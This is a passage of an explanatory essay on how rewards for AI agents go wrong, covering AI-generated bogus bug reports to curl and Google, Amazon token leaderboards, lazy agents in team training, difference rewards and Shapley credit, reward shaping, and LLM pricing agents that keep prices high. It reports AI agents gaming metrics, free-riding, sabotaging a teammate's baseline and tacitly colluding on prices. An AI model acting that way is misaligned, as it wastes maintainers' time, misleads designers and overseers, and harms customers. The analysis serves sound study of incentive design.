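TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's security policy, which now states that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. Reports dropped after the payments stopped. But curl had moved its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg told Computer Weekly that this move had an immense effect on volume. HackerOne's figures are also evidence against a purely financial explanation, because other open-source projects that paid bounties on the platform, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable rise in reports.

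In March curl went back to HackerOne, still paying nothing for reports, and the reports returned. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026, daniel.haxx.se) that by late April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, but this time 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. When someone asked what curl had done to improve the quality, an account named bagder, evidently Stenberg's, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

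The bounty probably encouraged some of the slop in 2025, but reports could flood in without it. Reporters could still earn public credit for a find, and some may simply have wanted to help. More importantly, the newcomers had started to find real flaws. For every 100 reports in 2024, 15 of which described real flaws, there were now about 400, with 60 real flaws. The newcomers were finding real flaws faster than anyone could check them.

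Even confirmed vulnerabilities are an imperfect metric, because some matter far more than others. Stenberg complains that AI models now find bugs in strange combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use. Each one still needs a fix, a public advisory and an entry in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. "We save no users", he wrote of this work. But on 15 September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, using the company's new scanner, reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

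### Other bounties meant for people

Turso, a database project, offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a bug that corrupts data. It ended the offer after almost a year because its maintainers were spending days closing bogus submissions, according to tjek's summary in *Turso Retires Bug Bounty Program Due to Overwhelming AI-Generated Slop Submissions*. The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards, also stopped taking new reports. SecurityWeek attributes that pause to a surge of AI-assisted research that exceeded the capacity to handle it, which is a different problem from bogus submissions.

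Google's bounty for its open-source code followed a similar course. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google complained in March 2026 of reports that described hallucinated ways to trigger a flaw. It began to require better proof for some reward levels, such as reproducing the bug in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service. But on 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities until at least early 2027. Google's explanation, quoted in ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026), was that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid. Google's statement gives no counts, so outsiders can't compare its record with curl's.

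Keverenge (2026) points out in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had spent much of the year praising AI for finding bugs. A security team can find the same tool valuable when it checks the output itself and a nuisance when strangers forward the output unread.

In most of these cases, a person uses AI and then submits the report. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, can do both steps itself. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes users setting such agents to search projects for flaws and report them unaided. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many submitters could no longer answer maintainers' questions about their findings. He took this as a sign of automation, but it doesn't show how many reports came from agents acting alone.

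Agents have also gone after small payments for fixing code. On Algora, a website where projects offer bounties for open tasks, one developer spent $20 running Anthropic's Claude model over 80 fresh listings for 48 hours. clawdbytes (2026) reports that none of its fixes succeeded. Legitimate bounties of $50 to $1,000 attracted between 8 and 158 attempts within hours. If 50 equally good attempts compete for $100, each is worth $2 on average, which might cover an agent's costs but is too little to pay a person even for reading the task. A second informal survey, *Bot Farms and Dead Repos*, also found rival fixes within hours and sometimes minutes. Both accounts are anecdotal, and neither shows how often agents get paid. The agents may be driving people away from these bounties without earning much.

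### Token leaderboards at Amazon

In the Amazon case, the agents worked for the people the metric measured. Amazon wanted its software developers to adopt AI. It set a target for more than 80% of them to use AI each week and began tracking their consumption of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported, in *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, that some employees were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool modelled on OpenClaw, to give agents needless tasks and raise their own token counts.

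When people used AI by typing questions into a chat window, the length of their working day limited their token count, and a high count at least meant that they had spent time with the tool. An agent can consume tokens while its owner does something else. A false claim also cost the employee almost nothing, because Amazon paid for the computing.

Amazon had told staff that it would not use the token figures in performance evaluations. Several employees believed that managers were watching anyway, and this belief made the figures act as a reward. One of them told the Financial Times, "When they track usage it creates perverse incentives".

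Much of the later coverage goes back to a second Financial Times report, which heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* summarises. The report again described staff giving agents pointless tasks, this time to climb KiroRank, a ranking that employees had built around Amazon's coding tool Kiro. Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May and told Fortune (2026) that it was a trial version that only some employees had used. 404 Media adds independent evidence, since several employees admitted to its reporter that they had cheated. One had cheated after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

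According to 404 Media, Amazon said it closed the ranking because the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. That may be partly true, but the token count could not establish it, because needless tasks raised the count just as useful ones did. The case is good evidence that people gamed the ranking, but none of these reports includes an estimate of how many tokens employees wasted.

The Miami Herald, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon replaced the ranking with a count of AI-assisted code that goes into use, which it calls "normalized deployments". This count is harder to inflate than token use, but a developer could still raise it by splitting one change into several small ones, unless the normalization corrects for that.

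### Deposits and entry fees

An obvious way to deter cheap claims is to charge for entry. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000. A slop report costs $5 to produce and succeeds one time in fifty, so its sender makes $15 on average. If the designer requires a $20 deposit and keeps it when the report fails, the sender loses $4.60 on average. A careful researcher who spends $200 worth of time for a 30% chance of success still makes $86 on average, down from $100.

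The deposit is harder on newcomers than this average suggests, because they don't know their odds, may not have the cash to spare and have no record that would persuade the designer to waive the charge. Stenberg considered a small entrance fee for curl but decided against it. He argued that international payments and refund disputes would make work for the maintainers, and that the fee would keep out some people with real findings. A fee would seem even odder now that curl pays nothing, because it would charge volunteers for the chance to help.

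Deposits that depend on the verdict also give people a reason to dispute it. HackerOne already does something similar with reputation points, which a reporter loses when a project rejects a report as not applicable. Stenberg called this a mild deterrent in *curl bug-bounty stats* (daniel.haxx.se). To avoid the loss, some reporters argue for a label that carries no penalty, which takes up more of the maintainers' time.

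A deposit also works only if someone can eventually tell good claims from bad. The town cannot tell a bred pest from a wild one, so it would return the breeder's deposit along with everyone else's. If it instead kept a 4.50 fee on every claim, that would amount to cutting the bounty to 5.50, and the town would lose the same two catchers.

### Identity checks and bans

According to LWN, Stenberg tried softer measures before closing the bounty. He asked people who submitted reports to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Ridiculing offenders in public helped somewhat.

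Checking each reporter's identity would make bans enforceable and stop one operator from posing as many, a trick that also works for bidders in auctions. But it would not stop people from submitting slop under their own names. It would also burden nearly every reporter, because most of curl's reports come from people who have never contacted the project before. Many of them use pseudonyms, some presumably for good reasons. A minimum account age, which Stenberg has put on his wish list for a reporting system, would be less intrusive. However, an honest first-time reporter would have to wait to report a live vulnerability, while an operator of agents could open accounts in advance and let them age.

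Some projects ban agents. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular open-source projects, found such bans in 13.8% of cases. Some policies include instructions to agents not to submit anything. A ban doesn't harm honest newcomers who work without agents. But it works only if agents read and obey the policy or maintainers recognise agents' work, and it blocks good fixes along with bad ones.

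### Caps and closures

If the town limits each claimant to 100 pests, the catchers lose nothing and the breeder can sell only 100. The town then pays 6,000 for 500 removals, or 12 each instead of 20. The gain disappears if the breeder registers under five names, so a cap per claimant depends on a reliable identity check. A cap on the total protects the budget but favors fast claimants, and agents are usually faster than people.

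A cap can also interrupt the work of good claimants. A limit of one report a week would hardly affect a newcomer with a single flaw to report, but a skilled researcher who has found ten would have to delay reporting nine of them.

In July 2026 curl set the strictest possible cap on vulnerability reports, accepting none for a month. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, that the maintainers recovered and caught up on other work, and that no emergency arose. He had feared a backlog on reopening, but in his letter of 8 August he counted only seven reports in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability of low severity. One quiet month is limited evidence that closing is safe. The serious flaw that Anthropic's researcher reported in September might have waited weeks if she had found it in early July.

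### Paying for verified results

The town would do best to pay for a fall in the number of wild pests, since breeding does not lower it, but such a fall is hard to credit to any one catcher. Credit is easier to assign for software flaws, because a reporter can supply a reproducer, a short program that triggers the flaw when the maintainers run it. In its revised bounties for Android and Chrome, Google now prefers short reports that contain little besides a reproducer, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

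Requiring a reproducer moves work from the few people who check reports to the many who send them. It also filters out flaws that a model has invented. But a reproducer does not establish that the behaviour matters. Stenberg often receives demonstrations of things that curl's documentation already warns about. Turso also asked for demonstrations, but its maintainers still had to work out which ones were fake. Google's pause in October came six months after it tightened its standards of proof, though it required the stronger proof only for some reward levels.

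Since 26 October 2026, curl has instead asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, so this covers most of the work. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to study unfixed flaws.

Stricter proof is harder for honest newcomers to provide if they have less skill. A user who has seen a program crash but cannot isolate the cause may give up, and the project loses a real lead. A good AI agent can write the test case needed to reproduce the crash, so the requirement may favour agents over human beginners. That suits a designer who only wants safer software, but not one who also hoped the bounty would bring new people into the project.

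## Team rewards and agents that earn them through others' work

A bug bounty pays for individual claims, so curl's maintainers at least knew which account had sent each report. But when several agents produce one result, the designer often sees only that result and bases everyone's reward on it. An agent can then free-ride, collecting the shared reward while leaving the work to others.

Economists attribute free-riding in human teams to people's wish to avoid effort when their colleagues' work can hide how little they do. Teams of trained AI agents also end up with idle members, but often because training did not teach those agents anything useful to do.

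### Holmstrom's result on teams

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which nobody can observe how hard each member works, so pay can depend only on total output. In a two-agent example, the agents choose efforts e₁ and e₂ and produce an output of e₁ + e₂. An effort of e costs the agent e²/2, and the surplus is the output minus both costs. Extra effort adds output at a rate of 1 and cost at a rate of e, so the surplus peaks when both efforts are 1. Output is then 2, the efforts cost 0.5 each, and the surplus is 1.

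Suppose the agents split the output equally. Agent 1 ends up with:

*(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2*

Each agent now earns only half of what its extra effort produces, so each works at 1/2. Output falls to 1, each agent's effort costs 1/8, and the surplus is 0.75. Both agents would be better off if both worked at 1, since each would get 0.5 instead of 0.375, but neither gains by switching alone. Larger teams lose a greater share of the possible surplus. If ten agents share equally, each works at 1/10, and the surplus is 0.95 out of a possible 5.

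*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's paper, proves that no rule for splitting a team's output can make the efficient efforts an equilibrium if it always hands out exactly what the team produces. Suppose output falls short by a small amount, ε. The designer can't tell who slacked, so the rule has to cut every member's pay by enough to make slacking unprofitable. At the efficient efforts, a member who causes the shortfall saves almost exactly ε in effort, so everyone's pay must fall by about ε. In a team of n, these cuts add up to about nε, but the rule can cut total pay by only ε because it must hand out everything the team still produces.

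The designer can solve this problem by dropping the requirement that total pay equals output. If each agent receives the full output, agent 1 gets e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2 after the cost of effort and chooses an effort of 1, and agent 2 does the same. The designer then owes 4 for an output of 2, but can recover the difference by charging each agent a fixed fee of 1, which does not affect how hard they work.

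| Pay rule | Efforts | Output | Total pay | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Agent 1 keeps everything | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each gets the full output | 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Each gets the full output, less a fee of 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last rule balances the budget only when nobody slacks. If output drops to 1.5, each agent gets 0.5 after the fee, and someone outside the team has to keep the remaining 0.5. Holmstrom saw this as a role for an owner who does not do the team's work, and as an advantage of firms with such an owner over partnerships. But in this example the owner keeps 2 minus the output, and so would profit from bribing one member to slack.

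Border gives another rule that restores efficient effort, a bonus paid only if output reaches a threshold. In the example, the designer could pay each agent 0.9 if output reaches 2. If one agent works at 1, the other then nets 0.4 by doing the same and gets nothing by working less. But this rule has other equilibria. If both agents are idle, neither will start, because reaching the threshold alone would cost 2, more than the 0.9 bonus. One agent can also work at 1.3 while the other works at only 0.7, which is free-riding again.

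These results assume that agents care only about their average pay. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that breaking the budget does not generally restore efficient effort when agents dislike risk. With risk-averse agents, a rule that balances the budget can sometimes succeed by punishing all but one agent when output is low. Standard training methods raise an AI agent's average reward, so Holmstrom's assumption probably fits agents trained this way better than it fits people.

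### Why agents with no motive to shirk end up idle

An engineer who trains AI agents can give every agent the whole team's score, because a score, unlike pay, doesn't have to be divided among the team. In Holmstrom's model, this rule restores efficient effort. Effort also doesn't lower an agent's score unless the engineer adds a penalty for it, such as one for long answers. With a shared score and no penalty for effort, an agent gains nothing by leaving work to others.

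An agent that is rewarded for its team's results may fail to learn its own part of the task. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes the actions that precede a high reward more likely. When the reward belongs to a team, training also has to work out how much each agent contributed, a problem called credit assignment.

Suppose 100 agents each act at random. A good action adds 1 to the team's score and a bad one subtracts 1. An agent that chooses a good action instead of a bad one raises the score by 2, while the other 99 choices typically move it by about 10 in either direction. The agent would need roughly 400 trials to tell with reasonable confidence that its good action is better. Until then, training will often reinforce its bad actions because its teammates happened to do well.

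Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how learning from a shared team reward can leave one agent idle. They imagine a two-player soccer team trained on the number of goals it scores. One player happens to become better at scoring. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs to improve. They call this the "lazy agent" problem, although the idle player is doing what helps the team most at its current level of skill.

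Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained pairs of agents on simple grid games in which each agent saw only a few squares around it. In one game, Fetch, the agents carry items across a map, and the team scores 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. The researchers tried nine designs on seven tasks and ran each ten times. A single controller for both agents did badly, and so did two independent learners that each received the team's score.

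Value decomposition did much better. It estimates the team's future score as the sum of two parts, one for each agent, each based on what that agent has seen and done. Training uses only the team's score and adjusts both parts whenever their sum is wrong. Over time, each part comes to track its own agent's contribution. In Fetch, an agent's part rose just before that agent made a delivery.

This was not enough in the version of Fetch where the agents had to share one corridor. One agent stayed lazy until the researchers made both use the same network, so that anything one agent learned was available to the other. When the researchers also gave each agent a label identifying its role, the pair learned the task perfectly. Sharing a network was less suitable for another game, in which one agent's actions were worth ten times as much as the other's.

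### Lazy agents in jointly trained language models

Language-model agents can be lazy even when they share a network. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, an existing method for training two agents to solve maths problems in turns. One agent plans and checks progress, while the other does the reasoning. Both run on the same model with different instructions. ReMA rewards the pair for a correct final answer and applies that same reward to every turn.

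Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the model's access to one agent's message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. As ReMA training went on, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero. The reasoning agent often returned blanks or repeated the planner's message, leaving the planner to do nearly all the reasoning.

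On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, accuracy was 75.0% before training, 74.4% after it, and 75.6% when the researchers also told the agents not to give trivial replies. These differences are only a few problems each and prove little by themselves. The average over seven sets of problems is more informative, and it shows no benefit from adding the second agent. With a model of 7 billion parameters, the ReMA pair averaged 51.97%, which was higher than the 50.24% for untrained agents in the same two roles but lower than the 55.08% for a single agent that the researchers trained on its own.

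Zhang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the conversation. If two conversations both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn of the short one gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the long one gets 1/6. Training then reinforces the short conversation more strongly unless the long one's updates are at least three times as large before the division. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula favored them. Although nobody meant to discourage effort, the division acts like a small penalty for each turn, which makes this case closer to Holmstrom's than the soccer team is.

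Zhang and colleagues also claim that training penalises short conversations less when the answer is wrong, but their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number enlarges penalties as well as rewards. Correct answers should therefore bias training towards short conversations, while wrong answers should bias it towards longer ones.

Their remedy removes the division, adds a reward for messages that influence what follows, and trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helps. The 7-billion-parameter pair then averaged 58.43%, better than the single agent. In a follow-up test, restoring the division lowered accuracy on all four problem sets, for example from 52.34% to 47.85% on olympiad problems. Removing the influence reward instead lowered olympiad accuracy to 45.31%. The division therefore seems to be one cause of the weak results,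 but not the only one. Agents may also be able to game the influence reward, because a message can change what a partner writes without improving it. The reward for correct answers limits this risk, since agents that confuse each other would get fewer problems right.

### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

A more direct answer to noisy credit is to compare the team's result with the result it would have had without the agent. The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea in the late 1990s. Write z for the actions of all the agents and G(z) for the team's result. The difference reward for agent i is:

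*Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i)*

If agent i changes its action and the others do not, the second term stays the same because it leaves out agent i. Dᵢ therefore changes by the same amount as G, so anything the agent does to raise its own reward raises the team's result equally. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, by Wolpert and Tumer, calls a reward with this kind of alignment "factored". They named their version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

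The team's score, G, is itself factored, since an agent that raises it benefits the team. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the general rule that a designer can subtract from G anything that depends only on the other agents' actions. The subtraction removes noise. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes it as stripping out the other agents' activity and leaving the effect of the agent in question. In the example with 100 agents, the other 99 contribute the same amount to both terms, so their contributions cancel. The difference reward is 1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one, so an agent can tell them apart after trying each once.

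The noise disappears completely there because the contributions are simply added together. Usually, though, a designer cannot give every agent a reward that is both factored and entirely free of the others' influence, according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. That paper also describes a variant that subtracts the result the agent would get on average across its possible actions. This variant is easier to learn from but harder to calculate.

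Difference rewards also lead agents to choose efficient efforts in Holmstrom's model. Without agent 1, output is e₂, so agent 1's reward is (e₁ + e₂) − e₂ = e₁. Each agent receives what it produced and chooses an effort of 1, and the payments add up to the output. This doesn't contradict Holmstrom's theorem, which assumes that nobody can work out an individual agent's effort. A designer who can calculate what the team would have produced without agent 1 can work out agent 1's effort.

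### Where difference rewards break down

The guarantee holds only if an agent cannot affect the second term, its baseline. Suppose agent A searches an archive while agent B acts as a backup that would find the same document. Removing A would not change the result, so A's difference reward is 0. If A deletes B's notes, the team depends on A, and A's reward rises to 1 although the result is no better. A gained by lowering its baseline, much as the chemical plant in Perm did. A designer can prevent this by calculating the baseline from a separate run that A cannot influence.

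Such runs take a lot of computation, because comparing the result with and without each of 300 agents requires 300 additional runs. Companies already advertise teams of that size. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey by Chenchen Zhang (2026), cites the Chinese company Moonshot's report that its Kimi K2.6 system can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. The survey covers 84 works and finds only one that explicitly estimates what would have happened without a particular message. Outside a simulation, a separate run may be impossible. For example, after an agent emails a customer, nobody can observe how the sale would have gone without the email. Sunehag and colleagues gave a similar reason for not using difference rewards, which can require knowledge of the whole system's state.

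Difference rewards also work poorly when agents' contributions overlap or depend on each other. Suppose a report is worth 1 if one agent finds a document and another interprets it, and 0 otherwise. Removing either agent loses the full value, so each gets a difference reward of 1, and together they get 2 for a result worth 1. If either agent could have done the whole job alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get 0.

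The total doesn't matter much for a training signal, but it does if the designer pays the agents' owners or uses the numbers to decide which agents to keep. A manager who removed every agent with a difference reward of 0 would lose both interchangeable agents and get no report.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this. It averages what each agent adds when it joins the team, over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. When both agents are needed, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each averages 1/2.

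| A result worth 1 | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent produces half | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both agents are needed | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Either agent is enough | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values for teams of language models and claims that they allow "no credit inflation or free-riding". They do prevent inflation, since they always add up to the team's result, but they don't always prevent free-riding. Suppose a job produces 1 only if both agents work, and the work costs one of them 0.6 and the other 0.1. The job is worth doing, because the total cost is 0.7. But each agent's Shapley payment is 0.5, which does not cover the first agent's cost, so that agent stays idle. A difference reward would pay each agent 1, which covers the cost but pays out 2 for a result of 1, so the designer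 again has to choose between balancing the budget and getting the work done.

Exact Shapley values also take much more computation, because they require the result for every possible subset of the team. Ten agents have 1,024 subsets, and each additional agent doubles the number.

### Difference rewards in language-model teams

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of agents in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets from the question alone. Under a shared reward, a useless Thinker would get full credit whenever the Solver could have answered correctly alone. Under this reward it gets no credit, and it gets negative credit if it misleads a Solver that would have been right. The same subtraction doesn't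 work for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer to score. Its reward instead combines the pair's score with the score it gets alone.

In the main experiment, the difference reward outperformed the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models. On MATH500, it scored higher for every model, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. On a smaller set of competition problems, one model improved from 42.5% to 52.5% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The difference reward also used extra computing for the solo runs, and the researchers did not give the shared-reward version the same extra computing.

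When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three of the finished pairs, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so these Thinkers were contributing something. But without the same test on pairs trained with a shared reward, it is unclear whether the difference reward made them useful.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to a larger team, in which a planner assigns subtasks to workers that can search the web and use other tools. Its method, SHARP, is named after the Shapley value but approximates it with a simple difference reward. For each worker, SHARP deletes its output from the record and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The planner's credit is the average of the workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. The planner and workers also receive a shared reward for a correct answer and another for using tools properly.

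On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require linking several facts, SHARP scored 50.76, compared with 47.00 for the best competing method that rewarded only the team. Giving the additional credit to the planner alone raised the score to 47.60, and giving it to the workers alone raised it to 48.00, so most of the gain came from crediting both. The share of workers whose removal would have made a correct answer wrong rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, while the share whose removal would have corrected a wrong answer fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

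That leaves more than 80% of workers with no measured effect even after training. Many may have been unnecessary, as the paper suggests. But two workers that find the same crucial fact also score 0 each, like the interchangeable agents above, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work was wasted. The method can also overstate a worker's effect, because it deletes that worker's output and leaves the others' work unchanged, even if a teammate would have filled the gap.

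The planner's reward creates another risk, which the paper does not test. If the planner assigns two workers to check the same fact, the team becomes more reliable, but the planner gets less credit for them because neither is essential. It would earn more by dividing the job into a chain in which any one worker's failure ruins the answer. The shared reward for correct answers discourages this only to the extent that such failures happen in training.

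### Guiding agents without changing the game

Sometimes agents receive rewards so rarely that they hardly learn. A designer can add extra rewards for progress, which researchers call reward shaping. If these are poorly chosen, the agent can pursue them instead of the intended goal. For example, if a designer gives a delivery robot a point each time it approaches the depot, the robot may walk back and forth to collect points.

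Potential-based shaping prevents this by charging the robot for walking away. The designer gives every state s of the system a value Ψ(s), its potential. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an additional reward:

*F = γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)*

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, a robot that climbs from a potential of 0 to 3 gains 3 points and loses them when it goes back. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the general argument. When the additional rewards are summed over T steps, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only γᵀΨ(final state) − Ψ(first state). If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, this total is the same whatever the agent does, so the additional rewards cannot change which behaviour is best.

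With several agents, the same reasoning applies to each one. Shaping changes an agent's total reward by a fixed amount whatever the agents do, so an agent that could not gain by changing its behaviour before still cannot. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on automating reward shaping, credits this extension to Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, who showed in 2011 that potential-based shaping does not alter the Nash equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse that any other shaping that depends only on the states before and after a step may change the equilibria of some game.

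Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. Suppose two robots share a team score. They get 10 if they lift a heavy crate together and 4 if each carries a small box. If one waits at the crate while the other carries a box, they get 2. Lifting the crate together is an equilibrium, but so is each carrying a box, because a robot that goes to the crate alone lowers the score from 4 to 2. The crate is the better choice for a robot only if its partner goes there more than one time in five. Robots that start out clumsy or unlucky may therefore settle on boxes.

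The designer could assign a potential of 3 to being at the crate, so that a robot gains 3 points when it arrives and loses them when the round ends. Early in training, before it has learned about the loss, the robot will tend to visit the crate more often. If it then visits more than one time in five, its partner does better by joining it, and the pair can learn to lift. Putting the potential at the boxes would instead push the robots towards a score of 4. *SAT-MARL* (2020), a study of training agents to follow specifications, likewise notes that potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria but can raise or lower performance.

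The guarantee also requires the same discount factor for the hints as for the rest of training. *SAT-MARL* used 1 for the hints and 0.95 for most of its training, but reports that the mismatch made little practical difference.

Potential-based shaping preserves every equilibrium, so it cannot help when all of them are bad. The two agents that shared a pool of API credits had only one equilibrium, in which both used credits freely and finished 3 tasks each. To change that, the designer has to change what the agents are rewarded for. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows how with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. With this change, an agent in the credit pool that used credits sparingly would score 12 instead of 10 if its partner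 also used them sparingly, and 10 instead of 6 if its partner used them freely.

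## Rewards that depend on rivals or reviewers, and how agents collude to earn them

Many rewards work only if agents don't cooperate, unlike those in the last section, whose designers wanted cooperation. Prices stay low in a market because each seller can take customers from the others. A firm that has one agent check another's work relies on the checker to judge it independently. Agents can defeat such rewards by colluding. Sellers can stop undercutting each other, and reviewers can approve each other's work without reading it.

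### When collusion pays

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day if both charge a high price and 5 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 15 that day and its rival earns less than 5. If they set prices only once, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other did.

Sellers that meet every day can threaten each other. Suppose each charges the high price until the other cuts, and then competes for ever, a strategy that economists call a grim trigger. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a seller gives tomorrow's profit relative to today's. It is low for an impatient seller, and also for one that expects the market to close soon. Write πC, πD and πN for the daily profits from colluding, defecting and competing. A seller that always colludes values its profits at:

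*πC + δπC + δ²πC + … = πC/(1 − δ)*

A seller that defects earns πD once and πN on every later day, which is worth:

*πD + δπN/(1 − δ)*

Colluding is at least as good if πC ≥ (1 − δ)πD + δπN, which rearranges to:

*δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN)*

Suppose a seller earns 10 per round by colluding, 15 in the round it defects, and 5 in every round after that. The threshold for its discount factor, δ, is (15 − 10)/(15 − 5) = 0.5. A seller with a δ of 0.9 values collusion at 100 and defection at 60, so it colludes. With a δ of 0.2, the values are 12.5 and 16.25, so it defects.

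The same condition applies to the two agents that shared a pool of API credits. If we replace the three profits with their results of 6, 8 and 3 tasks, restraint can last if δ is at least 0.4. Patience would help the designer in that case, but in a market it helps the sellers at the customers' expense. In both cases the condition shows only that cooperation can last, since competing every day is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are.

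A threat is weaker if the rival may not notice the price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the rival notices with probability ρ, the threshold rises to (πD − πC)/(πD − πC + ρ(πC − πN)). In the example this equals 1/(1 + ρ), so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the rival notices half of all cuts.

### Software that learned to charge more

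In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested whether pricing software could reach such an arrangement by itself. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of how profitable each one is in each situation. The programs competed in a simulated market and learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they could not communicate. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both went back to the high price.

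Critics doubted that this could happen in a real market. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, and a shop that changes its prices once a day would need several centuries to complete them. Competitors could also exploit such programs easily.

Language models don't need that practice because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, give the formula for demand or reveal that the rival was also a program.

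With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92. Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, 21 times each, and a shopkeeper could have written either one without intending to fix prices. One version reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, and prices averaged 1.69. The other repeated the goal of long-run profit and led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price.

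In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-only version with GPT-5.2, then two months old. After two years of AI progress, the agents still charged more than the competitive price. Their average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and their profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers also found that GPT-4 agents kept their bids low in an auction under one of two sets of instructions.

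The agents' notes suggested that they feared a price war. To test whether this fear affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 0.04 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The effect is small, less than a tenth of the gap between 1.47 and 1.92.

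Actual retaliation was also mild. Under the profit-only instructions, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other typically cut by only about 0.01 in the next round. A seller could therefore have undercut its rival fairly safely, so fear of a price war may have done more to keep prices up than the actual risk of one.

### Do high prices survive in messier markets?

In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, two sellers ran the same model and had the same information. Keppo and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time, using agents built on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

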